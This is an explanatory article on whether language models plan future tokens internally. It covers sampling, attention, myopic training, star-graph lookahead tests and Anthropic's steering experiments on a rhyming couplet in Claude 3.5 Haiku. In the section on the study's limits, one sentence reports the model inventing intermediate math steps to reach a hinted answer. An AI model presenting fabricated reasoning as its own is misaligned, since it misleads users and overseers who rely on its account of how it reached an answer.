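# Do Language Models Plan Ahead? Token Order, Internal Planning and the Effect of Prompts and Software

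## How a language model writes one token at a time

A large language model is a neural network that is trained on very large amounts of text and continues whatever text it receives. Most produce their output in small pieces, from beginning to end, and never go back to change a piece. Yet they finish rhymes, carry arguments to a conclusion and write long documents whose openings fit their endings. A human writer would need some foresight to do these things.

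Researchers disagree about how language models produce coherent text one token at a time. One view is that the model improvises. It chooses each word only when it has to output it, and the text stays coherent because each word closely fits what came before. The rival view, *latent planning*, is that the model chooses some later words in advance, within its internal computation, and that this early choice shapes the words in between. In a well-known test of latent planning, researchers look inside the network for a couplet's rhyme word before the model begins the line that ends with it. Judging such tests requires knowing how a model gets from a prompt to a sentence and where in that process a plan could exist.

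### Tokens and probabilities

A *token* is a word or a piece of a word, and language models read and write text in tokens. Most common English words are a single token. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An *autoregressive model* produces each token from all the tokens before it and never revises a token it has already produced. Most language models in use are autoregressive, though some produce text in other orders.

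The probability of a whole text is then a product, by the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This identity holds for any distribution over texts, including texts by an author who composes every sentence backwards from its last word. So left-to-right order does not by itself rule out any text, even one that took a lot of planning.

The correct probability of the next token also depends on what could come after it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "a" or "an". The probability of "an" is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that start with "an", and "an accountant" presumably makes up most of that sum. A network that gets the article right must somehow reflect the noun. It might compute the noun first or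 use a pattern learned from similar sentences, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

### One sentence, step by step

The textbook's example prompt is "So long and thanks for". Software first assembles the full input, which in a chat product includes the developer's instructions before the user's words. A tokenizer splits this text into tokens and gives each an index number. The network looks up a learned vector, called an *embedding*, for each number and passes the vectors through its layers. It then uses the top layer's output at the last position to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

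*Large Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, works through this process with the text "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities. Suppose it draws "all". It appends the word and runs the network again on the longer text, where "the" now has a probability of .77 and "your" .17. The chance of drawing "all" and then "the" is therefore .44 × .77, or about .34. After "all the", the next likely word is "fish", since the phrase is the title of a Douglas Adams novel. A full stop follows, then a special token that marks the end, and the loop stops. If the software had drawn "the" first, which would happen about one time in three, it would have had to continue from "So long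 and thanks for the", because the loop cannot remove a word once it has been added.

Developers adjust the randomness with a *temperature*, a number by which they divide every logit before the softmax. In the same toy example:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | .95 | .05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | .59 | .32 | .07 | .02 |
| 1 | .44 | .33 | .15 | .08 |
| 10 | .27 | .26 | .24 | .23 |

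As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. Sampling at temperature 1 can produce odd sentences, because the many improbable words together have enough probability that one is occasionally chosen. Greedy decoding is still useful for experiments because the same input always gives the same output, so a researcher who alters something inside the network can rule out chance as the cause of a different result.

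### Hidden states and attention

One run of the input through all the layers is a *forward pass*. Nearly all current models are transformers, networks that keep a vector of numbers, called the *hidden state*, for every token position at every layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers in each hidden state. At the first layer, a hidden state encodes little more than the current token, and at the last layer it encodes a prediction of the next one. Most research on planning is about what it encodes in the layers between.

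Each layer has a feedforward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately, and *attention*, the only component that brings in information from other positions. The layer computes a query vector qᵢ from the hidden state at position i, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from the hidden state at every position j up to and including i. The weight that position i gives to position j comes from a softmax over the scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, where d is the dimension of the key vectors. A mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weight is zero. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the values to the hidden state at i. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in their chapter on transformers, describe attention as literally moving information from one position's stream of vectors into another's.

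Because of the mask, a new token never changes the keys and values of earlier positions, so software stores them in the KV cache and computes only the new position at each step. Anything the network computed at position 5 and stored in that position's keys and values is still available at position 500.

Information moves only upward through the layers, which matters for planning. Each layer uses the output of the layer directly below it, at the same and earlier positions, so a result that first forms at layer 60 can reach later positions only from layer 61 upward. The model has to write that result as a token to return it to the bottom of the network, where all the layers can work on it again.

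*Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the standard procedure draws one token, discards the probability distribution and passes on only the token as the next input. One token from a vocabulary of 128,000, such as Llama's, carries at most 17 bits. The next input is the same whether "all" had a probability of .44 or .95. Zhuang and colleagues blended the discarded distribution back into the next input, without retraining, and four models improved on mathematics, code generation and PhD-level questions. So the distribution held useful information that the models had not fully recovered from the stored keys and values. Those keys and values are still available after the draw, however, and they preserve the work of the lower layers. They cannot reflect which token the software drew, because the random choice happens outside the network,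 after it has computed them. If the network's plan assumed "all" and the software draws "the", later steps have to adjust to "the".

### What a hidden state can hold

Emitting one token at a time fixes the order of the output but not what the hidden states represent, which may include words the model will emit much later or never. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an experiment in which researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They then decoded the hidden states in the middle of "crookedly" with a method that lists the words each state makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The top word was "orange" across a range of layers, and "edly", the token that came next,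 replaced it only in the last few. When the instruction was to work out 3² − 2 while copying, "nine" appeared at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones. These results show that a model can compute something other than the text it is emitting. They are not evidence of planning, because the instructions explicitly asked for the extra computation and the model was not preparing to write the fruit or the number.

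In a toy experiment, small transformers appeared to do work at one position that was useful only at later ones. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of random numbers. The right answer was the current number x at most positions, but at a random few it was the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. One layer can't compute ten sines at once, so the efficient solution is to compute the current number's sine at each position, even though it isn't needed there, and add the sines up at later positions. The ordinarily trained models appeared to do this. Their hidden states contained the sine of the current number after the first layer and the sines of the earlier numbers after the second.

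Wu and colleagues also trained "myopic" versions, in which errors at later positions could not influence what the network learned to compute at earlier ones. When the sum was required one time in ten, the normalized error was 0.97 for the myopic model and 0.016 for the ordinary one. A model that always answered zero would score 1.26. The task was designed to require preparation, so the result shows that transformers can learn to prepare, but not how much they do so in ordinary language.

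### Training on the next token, and on the whole answer

In *pre-training*, the model predicts each next token in a very large body of existing text. The penalty, or loss, at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the text continues with "all" at .44, the loss is 0.82; if it continues with "that" at .08, the loss is 2.53. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. Whatever the model predicted, the next position receives the true text, so during pre-training the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Engineers call this teacher forcing.

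Although each position is trained to predict only its own next token, training can also teach the network to prepare for later tokens. The training signal is a sum over all positions, and position 20 draws on position 5 through attention, so an error at position 20 also adjusts how the network computes the hidden state at position 5. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, separate the signal that shapes a given hidden state into three parts. Direct learning comes from the immediate next token, and *pre-caching* comes from later tokens through attention. Circuit sharing arises because the network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at positions where it has no use. This makes plans harder to identify, because information that seems to anticipate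 later text may be a by-product of circuit sharing.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text. Developers then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, still one token at a time, and on human preferences between pairs of responses. In the last of the four stages in Jurafsky and Martin's account, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, success is measured over a whole response. The model generates the response, a program checks it, and training makes the tokens of successful responses more probable. One of the textbook's problems asks how many cups of seed Herman's birds need from December to February, at a cup a day. The program checks the final number, 90, but the reward also makes the opening words, which set out the days in each month, more probable. Another prompt asks for an essay of more than 30 sentences with the keywords "waste", "material"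 and "meal", which a program can verify only once the essay is complete.

McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, contrasts pre-training, which makes a token more likely when it came next in the data, with reinforcement learning, which makes a token more likely when the sequence containing it earned a reward. He compares them to two chess programs that both output one move at a time, one guessing a grandmaster's next move and the other picking the move most likely to win. He is right that after reinforcement learning the model's probabilities are no longer just forecasts of existing text, but his argument leaves open how the network computes them. A reward many tokens away can teach a model to represent the goal in its hidden states, but it can also teach the model good ways to begin a response without representing the goal.

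### Instruments for looking inside

Since the finished text cannot decide the matter, researchers examine and alter the hidden states. They have four main ways of doing it.

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read a given fact from hidden states, such as the last word of a line that the model has only begun. If it succeeds on texts outside its training set, the hidden states contain the information, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model only ever wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many tokens ahead, though the task needs no planning. A probe can also calculate something that the network did not. Wu and colleagues chose their sine function partly because a linear probe could not calculate it from the input.

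*Activation patching* tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies the hidden state at one position and layer from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes. If it does, the output depends on something in that state. Repeating this over many positions and layers maps which states affect the output. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) combines patching with probes to find the position at which a planned word is represented. Because patching replaces the whole vector, it can locate an influence but can't identify which part of the vector's content is responsible. A patch that changes nothing is also hard to interpret, because the same information may be present at several positions.

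In *steering*, a researcher adds a chosen direction to a hidden state to push the output one way. In one of the Anthropic experiments, Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the direction for "Soccer" with an equal amount of the one for "Rugby", the answer changed to "Rugby". A result like this shows that the direction can control the output. But a strong enough push can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, and then a successful change is only weak evidence of how the model produces its normal text.

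*Transcoder features* give a more detailed view. Each number inside a feedforward layer contributes to many concepts, so the numbers are hard to interpret. A transcoder is a helper model trained to reproduce the layer's output from its input using a list of components, called features, nearly all of which are zero on any given text. Researchers name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more or less likely. They can set a feature to zero or multiply it (Hanna and Ameisen use a factor of five), and they can trace how one feature affects another on the way to the output. The names are human judgments, and the transcoder only approximates the layer it replaces. Tracing also treats the attention weights as fixed, so it can show how an "accountant" feature affected the next word but not why the network attended to particular positions.

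## The case that models choose each word only when they reach it

According to the improvisation view, a language model can write as though it had a plan without having one. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) report the criticism that a next-token predictor is only an "improv artist", whereas people imagine plans and revise them before acting. But improvising is not necessarily a weakness, because ordinary text is full of cues about what comes next, and a model that uses them well enough will rarely reach a point where it can't continue sensibly.

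### The article and the noun

The prompt about financial records shows how much improvisation can achieve. Suppose that after "Someone who handles financial records is" a model gives "an accountant" a probability of 0.6, "an auditor" 0.1 and "a bookkeeper" 0.3. The probability of the article is then a sum:

P("an") = 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7

The model has not yet chosen a noun. If the software draws "an", the probability of "accountant" rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and "auditor" has the remaining 0.14. If the software draws "a", only "bookkeeper" remains. Over many runs "accountant" appears 60 percent of the time, because 0.7 × 0.86 is 0.6. A writer who picked the noun first, with the same probabilities, and then added the matching article would produce the same sentences equally often. Because the two methods can't be distinguished by their output, however much they produce, Hanna and Ameisen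 looked for the noun inside Qwen-3 models.

Pre-training penalizes early commitment to a word. Suppose that at some position, real texts use "an" 70% of the time and "a" 30% of the time. A model that gives "an" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 there. A model that has already settled on "accountant" and gives "an" 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39, because it leaves only 0.01 for "a". This counts against models fixing on one noun before the article, though a model could still represent several candidates at once.

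Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, give the general form of the sum. For a prompt I and a next token x,

P(x | I) = Σ P(x | s) P(s | I)

where s runs over every possible response. They take this as a reason to think that next-token training teaches models to plan whole sequences. An improviser can accept the formula and reject the conclusion, since a weighted sum over all responses is compatible with never having picked one.

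Commenters on *Steering behaviour testing for non myopia in language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued about what a model's choice between "a" and "an" proves. One commenter, the pseudonymous writer Gwern, had tried two prompts on OpenAI's GPT-3. The first described a fierce orange predator from India in a zoo and stopped just before the article. GPT-3 preferred "a", which fits "tiger". The second described a clever orange ape from Indonesia. GPT-3 split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an" and wrote "orangutan" after either, which Gwern attributed to the many people who write "a orangutan". Gwern concluded that GPT-3 must infer the animal to predict the article, but conceded that wording such as "colored orange" might favor "a" through simple word statistics. When Gwern forced "an" in the tiger prompt, GPT-3 continued with "Indian tiger", which better fits the view that models choose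 each word only when they reach it.

The reply in the post's defense was that inferring "orangutan" only helps the model predict "an". Under the post's definition, a model is *myopic* if all its computation serves the next token, however much it infers about later ones. A non-myopic model would predict "an" less well in order to predict "orangutan" better. So the two sides agreed on most of what GPT-3 was doing but disagreed about what to call it. Another LessWrong post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, argues that training is not myopic even in this stricter sense, because it optimizes accuracy over the entire sequence. Researchers can measure how much accuracy a trained model gives up at one token to improve its predictions of later ones.

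### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues made the first precise attempt to distinguish two explanations of why earlier hidden states are useful at later positions. In *pre-caching*, the network computes features specifically for use at later positions. In *breadcrumbs*, the features that best predict the next token also happen to be useful later, without any preparation by the network.

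Their test uses the *myopic training* from the sine task, in which later positions still have access to earlier hidden states but each position is trained only to predict its own next token. The *myopia gap*, the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, estimates how much pre-caching improves prediction.

The synthetic task with the sines was designed to produce a large gap between the ordinary and myopic models, and it did. The gap persisted even when the sum came up only one time in a hundred. At that rate, about nine in ten of the sines were never used later (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), yet the ordinary model had a normalized error of 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic one. A network can evidently learn to compute values in advance even when it usually won't need them.

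Wu and colleagues also trained networks the size of the smallest GPT-2 on ten million multiplication problems, with one digit per token and the last digit first. The ordinary and myopic models both multiplied pairs of three-digit numbers without error. On four-digit by eight-digit problems, the ordinary model was right 99 percent of the time and the myopic one 26 percent. Padding the numbers with extra zeros helped the ordinary model but hurt the myopic one, whose accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39 to 5 percent. The ordinary model had apparently learned to do part of the multiplication at the positions of the added zeros.

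Ordinary language gave a much smaller gap. These models had the same 124-million-parameter architecture, and their losses were:

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions thus reduced the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. It reduced the myopic model's loss by 1.93, or 94 percent as much, although none of that model's positions had been trained to help another. In a further run, a network was trained only to predict the next token while reading its past hidden states from the frozen ordinary model. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the ordinary model's loss on the current token by only about 0.02.

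This is the best quantitative support for improvisation in everyday text, but it comes from a small model. When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upward. They concluded that the larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot. The Pythia models had already had ordinary training, so myopic training had to change existing behavior as well as add new behavior, which may explain part of the gap. The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, too short to reveal preparation for a distant paragraph.

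Rofin and colleagues found a far larger gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, where myopic models had a loss of 3.29 and ordinary ones had a loss of 2.53. The myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the story a passage was.

Rofin and colleagues then asked whether pre-caching explains why later tokens can be read from a hidden state. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, they switched off one feature at a time and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on all later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead and checked which features it used. Features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less to these predictions than features that mainly affected the next one. They call this strong evidence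 for breadcrumbs, but the correlation is computed over all features on average text, so planning that occurred only at the occasional rhyme would hardly change it.

The look-ahead also seems to be short. Yan and colleagues had two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters list 60 random human heights, and tried to predict later numbers from earlier hidden states. The predictions got worse quickly with distance but improved as the list grew, until hidden states explained nearly 80 percent of the variance eight tokens ahead in one model and almost all of it in the other. But the models used greedy decoding, so the first number determined the rest of each list, and some of this predictability could come from repetition in the list rather than a plan.

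Even a precise measure of pre-caching would not settle whether models improvise. A network might record at each position which token came before, so that later positions can find and copy a pattern. This is pre-caching, but the network hasn't chosen a later word. A model that works out "accountant" in order to choose "an" has chosen a later word, but it is leaving a breadcrumb rather than pre-caching. The noun helps it predict the next token, so myopic training would not discourage it from working out the noun early.

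### A path that models fail to find

Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument is about learning. They looked for a task in which the model never learns the right first token. They consider this a more serious problem than the familiar complaint that errors compound in next-token prediction. At one error per hundred tokens, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87 percent of the time, but they argue that software could detect the mistake and back up.

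Their task uses a star graph, in which several arms of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the center and the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them. Suppose the center is 5, the arms are 5→12→40→33 and 5→71→8→26, and the goal is 26. Working backward is easy, because only 8 leads to 26, only 71 leads to 8, and only 5 leads to 71. But the model must trace this whole path before it writes "71", because nothing near the center shows which arm is right.

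Standard training gives the model the true previous tokens. When it has to predict "8", it already has "5, 71", so it can find the connection that starts at 71 and copy the number at the other end. It can predict "26" the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. The model learns this simple trick early and then learns nothing more from those tokens.

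That leaves "71" as the only token from which the model could learn the backward search, and it provides very little guidance. If any step of the search is wrong, the answer is no better than a guess, so the training signal doesn't reflect whether the other steps were right. With C candidate operations for each of l steps, there are Cˡ combinations to try.

The researchers trained transformers and Mamba, a network of a different design, on up to 200,000 graphs until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models were right about 1/d of the time, where d is the number of arms, which is the success rate of guessing an arm. The researchers also put a random neighbor of the center in the first position. The models improvised from there, nearly always following that arm to its end whether or not it led to the goal.

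The networks were capable of the task, since they learned it when they had to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Training them to predict several tokens at once also worked on some of the easier graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects fiction. In a novel that runs from conflict to backstory to resolution, the author has to settle the backstory first. A model that sees the true conflict and backstory during training can learn to deduce the resolution from them, and never learn that the backstory was chosen to make the resolution possible. It would then write arbitrary backstories and force contrived endings onto them. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test this conjecture, and stories contain many more clues than a star graph.

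The basic failure persisted in *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), where autoregressive models reached about 20 percent accuracy on graphs with five arms. Changing the training objective can remove it, as *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) showed by also training a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens.

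The most informative follow-up is by Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, who asked for the first node only. There are then no later tokens on which to cheat, and the difficulty that remains is discovering the search. They trained each model on graphs of a single depth and counted a depth as reached if the model clearly beat guessing. The last two rows of the table show what models could do with more help:

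| Model and conditions | Steps of lookahead |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, examples in the prompt, reasoning switched off | 7 |
| Small transformer, easy and hard graphs mixed in training | at least 15 |
| Models trained to write out the backward search | 20 |

The fourth row, from earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, changes the interpretation of the original failure. Next-token training can produce deep lookahead inside a single forward pass if the training includes easy cases that help the model learn hard ones. Even without that help, fine-tuned models that had learned a shallower search could extend it to graphs of up to eight steps, although direct training on six, seven or eight steps left them guessing. Most of the small networks that succeeded also concentrated their attention on the path from the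 goal back to the center. Natural text is presumably closer to the mixed curriculum than to a set of equally hard graphs, since it contains many shallow cases, such as the choice between "a" and "an". The star graph result therefore shows that next-token training can fail to teach lookahead, but it is weak evidence that models trained on ordinary text have none.

### A fixed amount of computation per token

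Another argument for improvisation is based on the model's architecture rather than its training. A model passes every token through the same number of layers, whether the next word is "the" or the first move of a long proof. Principled planning means generating alternatives, working out where each one leads and comparing the results, which takes more steps for harder problems. A network with a fixed number of layers cannot add steps, so it must be doing something else between one token and the next, such as recognizing a familiar situation.

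The theory behind this is sound. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) cites results showing that fixed-depth transformers cannot solve tasks in which the number of sequential steps grows with the input, such as tracking a changing state through a long sequence. "Constant computation" is a loose name for this limit. A forward pass can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, but its total computation grows with the length of the text because attention has more positions to process.

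One reply is that attention gives the model access to results stored at every earlier position, so it does not start afresh at each token. The multiplication experiments show that models can learn to use these results. However, lower layers at later positions cannot access a result that forms in a higher layer. When a question requires two facts in sequence, a model may find the first in so late a layer that the remaining layers cannot look up the second. Biran and colleagues corrected up to 66 percent of such failures by copying the late result back into an earlier layer.

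The argument also concerns hard problems, and much of the apparent foresight in text is easy to produce. Choosing a noun before its article takes a few dependent steps, however long the document is, and seven may be more than enough. Heuristics will often be enough too. Xu and colleagues avoided Blocksworld, a benchmark of explicit planning, because shallow heuristics can score well on it. A limit on depth therefore still allows simple plans, and a model may succeed at a task that looks like planning without doing any search.

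Letting the model write out intermediate steps answers the argument more fully. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the text. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, models that wrote out the backward search learned to solve twenty-step graphs in only 20 training updates. Bachmann and Nagarajan see no conflict with their own result, since their task requires the model to make the decisive choice before it has written anything. This reply is also compatible with the view that models choose each word only when they reach it, because a model could write out a plan in the same way.

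## The case that models choose later words in advance

Rhyme is a good test of latent planning, because a poet who ignores the rhyme until the last word may find that no rhyming word fits the line.

### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of latent planning requires both forward and backward planning. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. The word must lie beyond the next token, since every model represents the next token before emitting it. In *backward planning*, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. In the sentence about financial records, a representation of "accountant" would have to cause the model to produce both "accountant" and the "an" before it.

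The forward condition excludes information that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. The backward condition excludes facts that the model recalls early but that don't influence the words leading up to them. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This is forward planning, but it doesn't meet the backward condition, because the model would presumably write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was called.

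Backward influence by itself isn't enough to count as a plan either. A representation of a poem's comic tone would shape many later words without leading to any particular one, and most people would call that style rather than a plan.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn much the same idea into a procedure. They subtract a feature that represents a later word at an early position and let the model continue. They count the feature as planning only if the next token changes, at least one other word before the later word changes, and the later word disappears. If the feature matters only at the position just before the later word, they call it improvisation. They leave a case undecided if the later word was already in the prompt. They do the same if the altered output is nonsense, because a strong enough subtraction could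 meet all three criteria simply by making the text incoherent. Their test is looser than Hanna and Ameisen's in one respect, since the words in between have to change but don't have to suit the later word.

### The rabbit at the line break

The best-known evidence for both kinds of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". With greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

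According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan. They expected it to write most of the line without regard to the rhyme. At the last word, one set of features would favor words that rhymed, another would favor words that made sense, and the model would choose "rabbit" because both sets favored it.

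To check, they used a transcoder with 30 million features and traced backward from the output "rabbit" to the features that had raised its probability. Such a trace produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of which features influenced which others. An important part of this graph ran through the newline token between the two lines, which the model processed before writing any of the second line.

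Features for the rhyming sound became active at "it", the last word of the first line. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the newline. Six tokens later, at "starving", the "rabbit" features strengthened other features that promote "rabbit" as the next word. The features at the newline also respond when the model reads about rabbits or habits, so they seem to be the ordinary features for these words and not specific to planning.

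### Changing the last word

An attribution graph describes the transcoder's approximation of the network, so Lindsey and colleagues treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by steering Haiku itself. In one set of tests they kept the second line fixed as far as "His hunger was like a starving", altered features only at the newline, and recorded how the model finished. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

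| Change at the newline | Most likely endings |
|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | crab, it 7%; rat 6%; bandit 3%; savage 3% |
| Suppress both and inject "green" | green 17%, gremlin green 14%, rat's green 10% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21%, lamb 5%, dragon 3% |
| Replace the "it" rhyme with an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% |

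When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model almost always ended the line with "habit" instead, even though "a starving habit" makes little sense. The "green" feature came from a different poem, where it had played the same role as "rabbit" did here. Injecting it produced endings in "green" at least 41 percent of the time, though the word neither rhymes nor fits the line. The last two rows show the effect of sound separately from that of meaning. Without the rhyme features, the model still chose animals, presumably because an animal fits after "like a starving". With a new rhyme, it mostly chose animals that matched the new sound.

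Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at different tokens, one at a time. The ending changed only when they did this at the newline. The injection is more informative than the suppression, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline. There was nothing to suppress at other tokens, but injecting "green" could in principle have worked at any of them.

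If the injection only pushed the word "green" toward the output, it should have worked best at the last token before the ending. Jacopin (*Planning or Improvisation?*, 2026) found that in small open models, even randomly chosen features have their greatest effect at that position, but steering there had no effect in Haiku. The simplest explanation is that the model retrieves the planned word from the newline when it reaches the end of the line.

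### Changing the words before it

These tests show forward planning in this couplet. To test for backward planning, Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph, for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit". The same "rabbit" features at the newline contributed to "like" by activating features that typically precede comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model kept the same opening but continued it differently, writing "His hunger was a powerful habit".

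The word after "was" depended on which ending the model represented at the newline. In the Texas sentence, by contrast, the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

The researchers also let the model rewrite the whole second line under each intervention, with 500 samples per experiment. The model restructured the line to reach the new ending. According to Anthropic, when the researchers injected "green", the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

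To test whether the result held beyond one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. One poem began with the moon's "gentle light", and without injection the model's second line ended in "the peaceful night". Injecting "green" changed the line to "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and injecting "rabbit" made the moon light "the path of a lone white rabbit". In a poem about boxes of books, the model used "rabbit" in a simile, as it had in the original couplet, and wrote of stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

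The 70 percent figure counts only endings, and the paper gives no figure for how well the lines led up to them. The printed examples vary in this respect. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the bot "tried to be helpful and green", where "green" looks tacked on. One of the printed successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", so the count may include near-synonyms. The evidence for forward planning therefore covers 25 poems, while the evidence for backward planning comes mainly from one couplet and a handful of examples. The paper also describes the model working backward on a math problem, where it was given a hint about the answer and made up intermediate steps that led to it.

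### Why steering is better evidence than prediction

A probe trained at the newline might predict "rabbit" even if the model had not planned the word. *Where's the Plan?* suggests that the newline may attend strongly to the end of the previous line and so collect information about its sound that no later computation uses. Steering rules this out for Haiku, because intervening at the newline changed what the model wrote.

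Steering also provides evidence against a subtler explanation, that the "rabbit" features only set a topic. A line about rabbits could mention one anywhere, but in most of the 25 poems the injected word came at the end, where the rhyme belongs. A topic also can't explain the chimpanzee result, because the researchers changed only the sound.

Removing "rabbit" at the newline makes the model drop "like a" three words before the rhyme and write a phrase that suits "habit" instead. A model that improvised could still make the couplet rhyme by picking a rhyming word at the last moment, but improvisation is a much weaker explanation for the change in the earlier words.

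### The limits of the study

The couplet shows that Haiku can plan the end of a line, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their transcoder may have lacked features for the other planned words, or the model may not always plan, and the study didn't establish which. Their attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published cases "existence proofs" and say the selection is biased.

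The transcoder is also an imperfect substitute for the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, tested its largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model. When the transcoder replaced the feedforward layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on half of a set of prompts that excluded easy cases. To study a single prompt, the researchers add back what the transcoder misses, so the output matches exactly, but the substitute may still reach it by a different mechanism. Their graphs also can't show why the model attended to the newline. These problems affect the steering experiments less because the researchers ran them on Haiku itself and could observe what it wrote.

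The original study covered one closed model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) repeated the couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a different tool. One network translates a hidden state into a written description, and another translates the description back. At the newline, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into hidden states and added the difference to the model's hidden state at the newline only. When this change was strong enough, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" ("His hunger was like a ferocious mouse") and "house", which appeared about equally often.

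This steering worked only about half the time, and some of the outputs were odd. Replacing the hidden state had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku it consistently produced "mouse" at the layer the earlier study had identified. A second method therefore supports the newline result in Haiku and gives weaker evidence for it in the newer Opus 4.6. Anthropic made both models, and its researchers did both studies.

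### What a sceptic may still say

Jacopin divides the Haiku result into three claims: that steering works at only one position, that this position is the newline rather than the token just before the rhyme, and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone could also be true of a model that improvises, if the effective position were right next to the output. The case for planning therefore depends on the other two, and the original researchers tested position on only one poem. They also chose the injected feature by hand. In one of Jacopin's tests, swapping the injected feature for another changed the size of the effect by four orders of magnitude. Outsiders cannot rerun the original experiment, and attempts to reproduce it in open models have given conflicting results.

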